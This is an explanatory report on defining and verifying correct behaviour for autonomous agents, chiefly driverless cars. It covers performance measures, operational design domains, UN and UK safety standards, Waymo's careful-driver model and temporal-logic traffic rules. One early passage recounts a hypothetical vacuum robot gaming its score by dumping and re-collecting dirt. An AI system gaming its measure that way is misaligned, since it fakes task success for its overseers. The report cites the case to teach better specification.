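# Whether a learned system does the right thing: defining correct behaviour for autonomous agents, choosing their sensors and verifying them

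## What it means for an autonomous system to do the right thing

An autonomous agent is a system that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse robots and some programs that trade shares. Many of these agents are now learned systems, whose behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. A large neural network may contain billions of interacting numbers, and an engineer can't tell from reading them what a driverless taxi will do when a child runs into the road. People therefore have to judge such a system mostly by how it behaves, and to do that they must first define correct behaviour.

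Giving that account is hard even for everyday tasks. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) that we expect a human decision-maker to take a "reasonable" course of action, but what is obviously reasonable to a person is very difficult to write down as requirements for a machine.

### The rational agent and its task

The usual starting point is Russell and Norvig's definition in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook on artificial intelligence. They call an agent rational if it does the right thing, and they define the right thing by its consequences. An agent's actions take the world through a sequence of states, and a performance measure scores that sequence. The measure scores the world rather than the agent's own estimate of how it did, because otherwise an agent could earn full marks by falsely believing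 it had succeeded. A car, for example, is scored on whether it hit a pedestrian, even if its software recorded no collision.

Whether an action is rational depends on the system's evidence. Let p be everything the sensors have delivered so far, k the knowledge the designers built in, and U the performance measure. The rational action is the action a that maximises E[U | p, k, a], the expected score given that evidence, knowledge and action.

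Because the definition includes the word "expected", an agent can do the right thing and still get a bad result. In one of the chapter's examples, a man crosses an empty street in Paris to greet a friend, and a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner flattens him. His decision to cross was rational, and no designer could build an agent that always takes the action that turns out best. Not knowing about a danger does not always excuse an agent, however. Someone who crosses a busy road without looking has no evidence of an approaching truck, but crossing with so little information is too risky, and they could have looked first. Judging whether an agent did the right thing therefore means considering what it could have found out as well as what it had perceived.

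The designer chooses the performance measure and can easily get it wrong. Russell and Norvig imagine a vacuum-cleaning robot that scores points for the dirt it picks up. It can maximise its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. They advise designers to score the result they want, such as a clean floor, rather than how they think the agent should behave. This advice doesn't fully cover driving, because traffic law often regulates the behaviour itself. For example, a car has to stop at a red light even when the junction is empty.

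To set out a task completely, Russell and Norvig describe it in four parts: the performance measure, the environment, the actuators (the parts through which the agent acts) and the sensors. Three of their examples, condensed and reworded:

| Agent | Performance measure | Environment | Actuators | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated taxi | A safe, legal, quick and comfortable trip that earns a profit | Streets and highways, the vehicles and people on them, passengers | Steering wheel, pedals, indicators, horn, a screen for the passenger | Cameras, sonar, satellite positioning, a speedometer and other instruments for the car's motion and engine, a keyboard for the passenger |
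| Part-picking robot | Share of parts that land in the right bin | A moving belt that carries the parts, and the bins | A robotic arm with a hand | A camera, and sensors for the angle of each joint |
| Refinery controller | A pure product, a high yield and safe operation | The refinery and its staff | Valves, pumps, heaters and screens | Gauges for temperature and pressure, and chemical sensors |

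The sensors an agent needs depend on its performance measure. The taxi needs a speedometer because its performance measure includes "legal". By the chapter's definition, an environment is effectively fully observable when the sensors detect everything relevant to the choice of action, and what is relevant depends on the performance measure. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) reaches the same conclusion through the mathematics of proving systems correct. Its example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. That requirement determines which sensors the car needs to check its own compliance.

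We therefore can't judge whether a car has enough sensors until we have defined what the car is supposed to achieve. A list like the one in the table is only a beginning, because "cameras" doesn't specify how far, how quickly or how reliably the cameras must see.

### A car passing parked vans

A single street scene raises most of these problems. A driverless car travels at 50 km/h along a straight city street with one lane in each direction. Vans stand in the parking lane beside it, and a pedestrian hidden by the vans may step out between two of them. The scene follows a hypothetical case study in *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), but the speed is added here.

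At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second. If the pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead (an illustrative figure), the car arrives in roughly 0.7 seconds unless it slows down. Whatever it should have done, it probably needed to begin before there was anyone to see. That raises several questions:

- How fast may the car pass the vans when nobody is in sight?
- How much clearance should it leave at the side, and may it cross the centre line to get it?
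- What must the sensors detect? A whole person, a pair of feet beneath a van, or only the fact that part of the street is hidden?
- How early must the detection come for the car to stop or steer clear, and how often may it fail to come?

The taxi's performance measure does not settle how fast it should pass a parked van or how much room it should leave. Safety favours a low speed and a wide berth, while a fast, comfortable trip favours the opposite. A car that passed every parked van at walking pace would rarely injure anyone, but few people would pay to ride in it. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026), a paper from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, treats safety, compliance, comfort and efficiency as constraints that all apply at once, in no order of priority. It identifies the tension between them as the hardest part of specification.

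Any answer also depends on where and when the car drives. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to operate, including roads, weather, speeds and times of day. For the parked-van scene, the domain includes inner-city streets, parking lanes with various types of vehicles standing in them, and pedestrians. A developer can make the problem easier by shrinking the domain, for instance by leaving out night-time or heavy rain. But as Shinde and colleagues stress, the domain establishes where a system may operate, not what it must be able to do there.

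Their remedy is to write requirements as "behavioural competencies". A competency specifies a goal-directed behaviour, the conditions in which the system must perform it, and the criteria for judging the result. For example, changing lanes is a behaviour, and it becomes a competency when the requirement specifies rain, a speed of 105 km/h, a target gap of 2 seconds, and limits on acceleration and spacing. A tester can then pass or fail a car on it. The parked-van scene needs a requirement of the same form.

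### Intended behaviour, specification and actual behaviour

Intended behaviour is what the people responsible for a system and the people affected by it want it to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. A specification is a written statement of required behaviour, precise enough for an assessor to tell whether a given run of the system met it. Actual behaviour is what the system does in operation. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind make a similar distinction, which Analytics India Magazine summarises as the "wishes", the "blueprint" and the "behaviour".

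The vocabulary differs between fields, and the word "intended" is easy to misread. In the car industry's main safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the intended functionality is what somebody has explicitly specified. Bosch engineers Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) follow this usage in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, and use "aimed" for what people actually wanted.

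Suppose the car's developers start from the safety goal in Nolte and colleagues' case study, that the car must prevent collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. They write a specification that covers pedestrians and parked vehicles, but forget that parked vehicles create hidden areas where there may be pedestrians. A car built to that specification can respond faultlessly to every person its sensors detect and still drive past the vans at 50 km/h, because no requirement covers people the sensors cannot yet detect. If it hits someone, it has still met its specification. Nolte and colleagues trace this failure to an incomplete description of the environment, and note that the cause would be the same whether the car ran on hand-written rules or machine learning. They would repair it by adding hidden areas to the car's model of the world and extending the required competency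 to include responding to hidden vulnerable road users. If the car is a learned system, the developers may also have to label hidden areas in its training data.

Suppose the developers repair the specification so that it requires the car to slow to 30 km/h (again an illustrative figure) beside a hidden area. The specification is now adequate, but the car can still fail to meet it. Its software may mistake the gap between two vans for a solid side panel, or its brakes may respond late.

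ISO 21448 covers insufficiencies of specification, such as a required level of braking that is too weak for the situation, and performance insufficiencies, such as an object detector that misses too many obstacles (*STEAM & MoSAFE*, 2023).

Validation checks that the specification, and the system built to it, match the behaviour people intended. Verification checks that the system's actual behaviour meets the specification the developers wrote. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the ISO 24765 definitions of both terms and repeats an engineers' mnemonic, in which verification means asking "Are we building the system right?" and validation means asking "Are we building the right system?"

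At its most exact, verification is a mathematical procedure. Seshia and colleagues describe its three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment and a property Φ that the system must satisfy. The procedure returns yes if S satisfies Φ in E. If it returns no, it typically supplies a counterexample, which is a run in which the system breaks the property. Whether the result is useful depends on the inputs. If E contains no hidden pedestrians, a proof that the car never hits anyone may be sound, but it is worthless on a street where vans hide pedestrians from view.

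Validation has no comparable procedure. Poddey and colleagues argue that a system's purpose, the context in which it operates and the way its builders realise it all resist complete description, and that each depends on the other two. In their thought experiment, an all-knowing observer sorts every combination of purpose, context and realisation into valid and invalid. Validation would then reduce to verification, because developers could check their system against the observer's list. Real developers have no such list, so they have to aim for a system without unreasonable risk rather than one without any risk. The argument rests on the nature of open environments, not on measurements, so it doesn't show how large the gaps in these descriptions are for any particular car. Restricting the operational design domain should narrow them, though it is hard to see how it could close them on a public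 street.

### From sensors to control

In a conventional driverless car, sensors deliver raw readings, and the perception system turns them into estimates of what is around the car, such as a stationary van 12 metres ahead with an open gap behind it. The planner uses these estimates to choose a path and a speed, and the control software converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration.

The argument about which sensors such a car should carry is mostly about cameras, radar and lidar. A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light that reaches it from each direction. A radar sends out radio waves and uses their echoes to measure how far away objects are and how fast they are approaching or receding. A lidar sends out laser light and measures the distance to the surfaces that reflect it, producing a three-dimensional set of points.

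A requirement on the whole car usually involves every stage from perception to action. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a rule that a vehicle which sees a pedestrian should stop at least ten feet (about 3 metres) away. Checking it means reasoning about how the system perceives a pedestrian in the sensor signal, what it then decides and how it carries out the decision, and each stage has its own kind of requirement. They think that verification within one stage may be feasible, but that connecting the stages into a claim about the car is much harder. Suppose a detector finds 99% of the pedestrians in a set of test images. Whether the car stops at least 3 metres away depends on which pedestrians the detector misses, how close they are, and whether it misses them for a single frame or for a full second.

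Some developers replace much of this chain with an end-to-end network, a single neural network that they train to go from sensor readings directly to a planned path, or even to steering and braking commands. This merges perception and planning, so unless the developers also train the network to report what it has detected, it produces no intermediate output, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead", for a tester to compare with the truth. Requirements on the whole car still apply. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the entire system rather than its learned parts, since a minimum distance from every object is easy to state, whereas it is far from clear what an exact specification for recognising a human being would look like. The requirements on the sensors also still apply, because no network can respond to a pedestrian who does not show up in the readings.

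### Why driving is the main case

Russell and Norvig chose the taxi as an example because there is no limit to the new combinations of circumstances that can arise in driving. They class driving as a task in which the agent perceives only part of the situation, shares the road with other agents, cannot predict events with certainty and has to act while its surroundings change. They described a fully automated taxi as "somewhat beyond the capabilities of existing technology". Companies now carry paying passengers in driverless cars, so engineers and regulators have had to write down what counts as correct driving, which earlier authors could leave as an exercise for readers.

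In June 2026, UN News (2026) reported on a draft United Nations regulation that would require automated vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers would have to monitor performance after deployment and fit vehicles with data recorders. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless objections block it within six months of the notification.

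Driving also has a more developed vocabulary than most other uses of autonomous systems, though its coverage is patchy. Shinde and colleagues list 21 behaviours for highways, city streets and freight hubs, but offer the list only as an illustration. They find almost no published benchmarks for the hubs, where trucks queue and dock. The operational design domain comes from the car industry and suits roads because they are fairly structured. Homes vary in other ways, and Leahy and colleagues call for a more general version that would cover the robots people may want to put in them.

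## Choosing the standard: human drivers, the law and acceptable risk

A driverless car that passes a row of parked vans at 50 km/h may be obeying the speed limit and may belong to a fleet that injures fewer people per kilometre than human drivers do. A careful driver might still have slowed down. Whether the car did the right thing depends on the standard, and lawmakers mostly choose from four. They can require the car to obey traffic law, to drive at least as well as a competent and careful person, to injure fewer people than the average driver, or to pose no unreasonable risk. The new United Nations rules and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act each combine several of these.

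### Obeying traffic law

Traffic law is the obvious place to start, because legislatures have already written it, other road users rely on it, and courts have long applied it. Parts of it are also easy to check, since a record of position and speed shows whether a car broke a numerical limit or crossed the line at a red light. China has developed this approach extensively. *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*, an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues UN papers on vehicle rules, describes a test method that divides driving into 12 core tasks and applies 398 criteria in simulation, on closed sites and on public roads.

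Other parts of the law call for judgement. California's basic speed law forbids anyone to drive faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, the visibility and the traffic, whatever the posted limit, so a car's speed alone doesn't show whether its driver complied. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade body for carmakers in the United States, objects to a UN requirement that automated cars "shall comply with traffic rules", partly because American states and cities write their own traffic laws, which vary and often leave room for discretion. The Alliance also thinks it impractical to maintain different software for every jurisdiction. This second objection has some merit for a privately owned car, which may cross three states in a day, but much less for a driverless taxi that never leaves one city.

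Legal compliance is also an insufficient standard. If the speed limit beside the vans is 50 km/h and the law is no more specific, a car can obey every numerical rule and still be going too fast to stop in time for a pedestrian.

### Beating the average driver

A regulator could instead count injuries. For example, if human drivers in a city injure 10 people in every 10 million kilometres and a driverless fleet injures 6, the fleet counts as 40% safer, regardless of which rules it breaks or how oddly it drives. This standard is appealing because it measures the harm we want to reduce.

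The average driver is a low standard, though. The human figure includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a machine that is never impaired or distracted already has an advantage. The comparison also has to cover similar driving conditions, because a kilometre of motorway exposes far fewer pedestrians to risk than a kilometre past a school. Nobody can measure the fleet's figure until its cars have already driven a great distance among the public.

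Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, object to the average for a different reason. When a person runs a red light and hits someone, a court considers whether a reasonable driver would have run that light, however many red lights the person stopped at over the previous twenty years. A fleet average spreads each dangerous act over millions of uneventful kilometres, so a company could have an excellent average despite a repeatable fault that would count as negligence in any human driver. *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety*, their 2023 paper, proposes that the law treat the computer driver as it would treat a person in the same situation, with the manufacturer responsible for any negligence. One practical attraction is that an injured pedestrian would not have to prove what was wrong inside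 a neural network.

Averages can also hide a shift in who gets hurt. In another illustrative case, human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians in some period, and a driverless fleet covering the same distance would kill 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 30%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half, so the added risk would fall on people who had not chosen to ride in the cars.

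The main argument against insisting on good behaviour in every case is that it could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, modelled this trade-off in their 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*. In nearly all the futures they simulated, letting automated cars onto the road when they were 10% safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Hindsight is also a problem, because a court sees the injured child and the half-second in which the car went wrong, but not the crashes that the same software avoided.

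The reply seems strong as an argument for allowing the cars at all. It is a much weaker excuse for a particular fault that the company knows about, because the company can usually repair the fault and keep the fleet. It also doesn't address shifted risk, since a model that counts total deaths leaves out who dies. On balance, the fleet average seems sensible as a condition for deployment but weak as a defence of any particular piece of driving.

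### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted two closely related texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, most of whose members require an authority to approve each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

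Both texts rest on two general tests. According to *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must operate without unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. The draft of the Global Technical Regulation used almost the same words, requiring performance "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The draft also had more specific clauses, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. The system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must detect and respond to relevant objects and events and aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The draft set no numerical performance thresholds and did not mandate any particular technology, so it left manufacturers to choose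 between cameras, radar and lidar.

The wording seems to have changed little before the vote. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the last round of changes to Regulation No. 185 dealt mostly with numbering and brackets, along with what the car does when it can no longer continue and what data it records.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports the Global Technical Regulation but criticises several of these clauses in its comments to the US regulator. It says the text doesn't define the careful driver or explain how a manufacturer would demonstrate equivalence. It also considers the ban on causing collisions unachievable, because sensors get obscured, people behave unpredictably and cars take time to stop. The carmakers have an obvious interest in softer rules, but their first point is right. Their second depends on what "cause" means. If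 a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car, the car's driving arguably did not cause the collision if its speed was prudent, but may have if it wasn't. The clause is therefore less absolute than it looks, but applying it means deciding how fast the car should have been going, which is the question we started with.

The carmakers would prefer to base the whole standard on unreasonable risk, which ISO 26262 defines as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. This concept allows for collisions that no driver could have prevented. It also lets engineers weigh a fault by how often it occurs and how badly it could hurt someone. A proposal from the engineering society SAE, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would apply that analysis to performance problems within the operational design domain that the manufacturer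 has declared. The definition sets no threshold, so two engineers can agree on a fault's frequency and severity and still disagree about whether the risk is reasonable.

In May 2026 experts considered a proposal to count animals among the road users a car might endanger. Some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the question to a later meeting.

### What counts as evidence, and when the rules apply

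To satisfy these rules, a manufacturer must run an audited system for managing safety, test the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and present a safety case for the approval authority to judge. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for its stated use. The manufacturer must then monitor the cars in service. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria.

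The manufacturer supplies the standard for a careful driver. A draft explanation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the careful driver as a general concept and asks manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it, allowing for national differences. They may compare the car with a model of a reference driver, define good behaviour and check for it, or do both. The draft does not presume that any approach is better than another. This flexibility suits a field where the science is unsettled, but two companies could meet the same regulation while holding their cars to different standards of careful driving.

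An earlier UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, was more exact. Its attached guidance models a careful driver who needs 0.75 seconds to start braking and then slows at 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². Numbers like these suit a motorway, where the main dangers are cars that cut in or brake. It is much harder to choose numbers that describe careful driving on a street with children and many parked vans.

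According to the United Nations notice, the parties to the 1958 agreement have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation enters into force when that period ends, about the end of January 2027. It will not bind a country that objects. UN News reported in June that the rules should enter into force in roughly a month, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) repeated the estimate in July, but for Regulation No. 185 that estimate was too early.

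The vote in June established Global Technical Regulation No. 26, but it doesn't bind any manufacturer directly. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and must give the World Forum its reasons if it decides that it cannot. Sidley's lawyers think the United States almost certainly won't turn the text into federal regulations. NHTSA is meanwhile updating its voluntary guidance and, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), is taking comments until 31 July 2027 on topics that include safety cases and how traffic laws differ from place to place.

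A British paper of 30 September 2026, in the same list, identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific assessment in the text, and assessments that match no requirement. The official guide to interpreting both texts is not ready yet. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records a plan to consider it for adoption in March 2027, so Regulation No. 185 could be in force for a month or more before governments have agreed on how to explain "competent and careful".

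### Britain's two conditions

Under the shorter test in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car qualifies as self-driving if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. The Act defines "safely" as to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The second definition avoids one of the carmakers' complaints about the UN text, because a single infraction does not prove that the car fails the test, but it raises the question of how low the risk must be.

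The Act leaves the safety standard to a Statement of Safety Principles, which the Secretary of State must prepare and lay before Parliament, but it sets two aims for that statement. Authorised automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with the vehicles than without them. The first aim resembles the UN standard. The second is closer to the fleet average, but it covers everyone on the road. Automated cars that drove faultlessly but led human drivers to crash into them more often might meet the first aim and fail the second.

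In June 2025 the government opened a call for evidence on what the principles should contain. At the time, it planned to have the Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027. The principles will matter a good deal because "a level of safety" equal to a careful driver's can be read in two ways. It could mean the injury rate that careful drivers would achieve across many journeys, or careful conduct on each journey. Koopman and Widen's objection applies only to the first reading.

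### Turning a careful driver into numbers

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has published a model for calculating what an attentive person would have done in a given traffic conflict. The model is called NIEON, for a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Real drivers glance at mirrors, passengers and phones, so in this respect NIEON is a higher standard than the average driver meets, and probably higher than most careful drivers meet.

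The hard part is deciding when such a driver would react. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, a 2024 paper by Waymo researchers led by Johan Engström, rejects the idea of a fixed human reaction time and argues that drivers respond when events contradict what they expected. An analyst looks at a recorded conflict and marks the moment when the first surprising evidence appears, such as a cyclist beginning to drift, and the moment by which the evidence has made the danger plain. When the danger builds slowly, these moments are further apart and drivers take longer to respond after the first. The researchers fitted this relationship to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, and it predicts a response time for a new case.

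The rest is mechanics. The simulated driver carries on at the original speed until the predicted moment and then brakes or steers. For straight-line braking, the speed at impact is

v = √(v₀² − 2ad)

where v₀ is the speed before braking, a is the deceleration and d is the distance left when braking begins. If 2ad is at least as large as v₀², the car stops in time.

Suppose the car is passing the vans at 50 km/h when a pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead, and that it brakes at 8 m/s² (all figures are illustrative). A driver who starts braking after 1 second has already travelled 13.9 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. One who starts after 0.6 seconds hits the pedestrian at about 9 km/h. That difference of 0.4 seconds could easily determine whether the pedestrian is killed or only bruised. But at 30 km/h, even the driver who reacted after 1 second would have stopped with about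 7 metres to spare.

In a 2022 study led by John Scanlon, Waymo's engineers used NIEON to test their own system on fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. They reconstructed the crashes in simulation and replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move with either the NIEON model or Waymo's system. The NIEON model avoided 62.5% of these collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75%. Waymo built both the system and the benchmark, and the study covered a small set of crashes in one city. It does show that simulations could refute the claim that a system is "as good as a careful driver" if a model such as NIEON defines that driver. The phrase in the UN texts is not specific enough to be tested this way by itself.

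However, the model covers only part of careful driving. It starts when a conflict arises and takes the car's speed at that moment as given. A good driver's most useful decision often comes earlier, when they see the row of vans and ease off the accelerator.

### A collision beside a school

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

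If those figures are right, the car reacted very well. The energy of an impact rises with the square of speed, so the child took less than a fifth of the energy that the model's human driver would have delivered. Assuming again that both brake at 8 metres per second every second, the car needed to start braking only about a quarter of a second before the human to produce the whole difference. Waymo gave the model's result but not the calculation, so outsiders cannot check where the analyst placed the first moment of surprise, on which the 14 mph figure depends.

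NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised appropriate caution, given that it was close to a school at drop-off time and young pedestrians were present. The agency noted that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. All of these conditions were observable before the child appeared.

Waymo's comparison cannot answer that question, because it puts the human driver in the same situation and so takes the approach speed as given. The same formula implies that the car could have stopped from about 26 km/h in the distance it took to slow from 27 km/h to just under 10 km/h. The modelled human driver, who brakes later, could have stopped from about 16 km/h in the braking distance left to them. These estimates are rough, because they assume steady braking and a child who runs the same path at the same moment, but they suggest that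 slowing slightly a few seconds earlier could have prevented the contact.

It doesn't follow that the car was negligent. A speed of 27 km/h is slow for city traffic, and many parents drive faster past their own children's schools. The right speed is also easy to pick after learning where the child was. A defender of the car could fairly ask what speed would have been cautious enough, and whether the car should keep to it beside every parked vehicle or only near schools at certain hours.

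California's basic speed law requires a prudent speed and the UN texts require careful driving, but neither specifies that speed. To make the car behave correctly, an engineer has to choose a figure and the conditions that trigger it: how close the hidden area is, how likely a child is to be behind it, and how far ahead the car can see.

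## Writing rules a program can check, and ranking them when they conflict

After engineers choose a prudent speed for passing parked vans, or a prudent gap to the car ahead, they have to state it precisely enough that a program can check from the log of a drive whether the car complied. Temporal logic lets them write rules that cover a whole drive and measure how close a car came to breaking them. The distances in such rules can come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. A car sometimes cannot obey every rule at once, so some developers also rank their rules in what they call a rulebook.

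### Stating a rule about a whole drive

Ordinary logic deals with statements that are simply true or false. A traffic rule has to hold over time, so temporal logic adds operators for time. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, use one of its simplest forms, linear temporal logic, which treats a drive as a sequence of moments. At each moment a basic statement such as "the car is behind the truck" is either true or false, and the operators build longer statements out of these:

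- "Always P" means that P is true now and at every later moment.
- "Eventually P" means that P is true now or at some later moment.
- "P until Q" means that Q becomes true at some moment and that P holds up to then.

Overtaking, for example, becomes a sequence in which the car is behind another vehicle, then to its left, then in front of it. Esterle and colleagues check a planner's candidate manoeuvres and allow only those that satisfy the rules. An assessor could use the same formulas to grade a recording afterwards.

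Most traffic rules need the temporal operator "always". *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes dangerous scenarios rather than rules. It relies more on "eventually" and "until", because a disturbance such as a car cutting in happens at some point and then ends.

German law requires a driver to keep far enough back to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a paper about using a large language model to make driving decisions, includes this rule, which in simplified notation is:

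always ( another vehicle precedes the car → gap > d_safe )

The arrow means "implies", and d_safe is a distance that depends on both vehicles' speeds and the car's reaction time. The researchers put the rule in a separate verification step rather than in the language model's prompt because they were concerned that the model might interpret it ambiguously.

The law is less precise than the formula. Under the German rule, the distance must "generally" be large enough. A contribution to the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) turns this rule into one a program can check. Legal experts first defined "large enough" through the stopping distance, which depends on the braking distance, the speed and the driver's reaction time. "Generally" allows exceptions, for instance when traffic starts moving after a wait, and nobody has a complete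 list of them. The researchers therefore wrote a strict and a lenient version of the rule. A car that passes the strict version has certainly complied, while one that fails the lenient version has certainly broken the law, because the lenient version applies only in clear cases, such as when neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and the speed is above 10 m/s. If a drive fails the strict version but passes the lenient one, a lawyer has to judge whether it was legal.

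### Scoring how close the car came

A true-or-false verdict treats a car that was one centimetre too close the same as a car that almost touched the bumper ahead. Signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities such as speed and distance, can give each drive a score instead, usually called its robustness. For the distance rule, the margin at any moment is the gap minus the safe distance, and "always" takes the smallest margin of the whole drive:

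robustness = minimum over time of (gap − d_safe)

Suppose four readings give margins of 5, 2, −1.5 and 0.5 metres. The robustness is the smallest of these, −1.5 metres. The minus sign means the car broke the rule, and its worst shortfall was 1.5 metres. If the third margin had been 0.1 metres, the car would have passed with a score of 0.1, and a tester would know to look more closely at that moment. "Eventually" takes the largest value instead of the smallest, because one good moment satisfies it.

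This is a better measure than the smallest distance between the cars, which takes no account of speed, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) points out. Five metres is ample in a car park but too little on a motorway. The margin accounts for speed because d_safe grows with it.

The score doesn't reflect how long a violation lasts, so a car that is 1.5 metres too close for a tenth of a second scores the same as one that stays that close for ten minutes. Scores for different rules also come in different units, so a margin of 2 metres on distance and a margin of 2 km/h on speed can't be meaningfully added unless someone decides how to convert one into the other.

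### Adding an exception for a car that cuts in

The simple formula is unfair to a careful driver. When another car cuts in, the gap shrinks at once, and the driver behind breaks the rule without having done anything.

Matthias Althoff's research group at the Technical University of Munich has worked on this kind of detail for years. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a paper from the group, note that national traffic law alone doesn't yield detailed rules. They also draw on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, and on court decisions. An exception for cutting in belongs on the left of the arrow, so that the duty lapses while the exception applies. In simplified form:

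always ( another vehicle precedes the car, and it did not cut in during the last T seconds → gap > d_safe )

Suppose T is 3 seconds, the four readings above are 4 seconds apart, and the other vehicle cut in just before the third. The third reading no longer counts, but the fourth still does because the 3 seconds have run out. By then the car has restored a margin of 0.5 metres. The robustness of the drive therefore rises from −1.5 to 0.5 metres, so the drive now satisfies the rule instead of violating it.

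The exception has drawbacks. Someone has to choose T, and the program has to remember the recent past and know which vehicle changed lanes, because the exception should not cover a car that itself pulls in too close behind another. On a busy motorway every new arrival restarts the timer, so a car could satisfy the formula for many kilometres while hardly ever leaving a safe gap. An engineer can add a condition to prevent this, but someone then has to check that condition too.

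In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz, Althoff and colleagues (2017) first write a rule with its vague phrases intact, such as "maintaining safe distance". They then replace each phrase with exact conditions on position, speed and acceleration, and verify each replacement in Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs. Isabelle also generates the code that monitors the car. Using Isabelle guards against mistakes in the mathematics, but it can't confirm that lawmakers would accept the chosen meaning of "safe distance".

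*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) compared earlier attempts to formalise traffic rules and found no comprehensive set. Several groups had formalised the safe distance, but rules for overtaking, right of way and zipper merging were often missing.

### Deriving a safe following distance

The formulas so far leave d_safe undefined. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) derives it as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the paper presents as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. No car can stay safe regardless of what other drivers do, because on a wide motorway vehicles on both sides could steer into it. RSS therefore sets limits on how badly a driver should expect others to behave, and requires the car to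 be safe within those limits.

Suppose one car follows another along a single lane. The lead car suddenly brakes as hard as the limits allow, at a rate B. The follower needs a response time t before it starts to brake. In the worst case it is accelerating during that time, at a rate a. If its speed at the start is v_r, it covers

v_r·t + ½·a·t²

before it brakes, and by then its speed has risen to v_r + a·t. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, which takes a further

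(v_r + a·t)² / 2b

to bring it to a stop. The lead car, which started at speed v_f, has meanwhile travelled v_f² / 2B. The follower needs a gap at least as long as the difference:

d_min = v_r·t + ½·a·t² + (v_r + a·t)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

The formula compares only where the cars stop, which is enough to rule out an earlier collision. RSS assumes that the lead car may brake harder than the follower has to, so once their speeds have matched, the lead car is slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the start or at the end.

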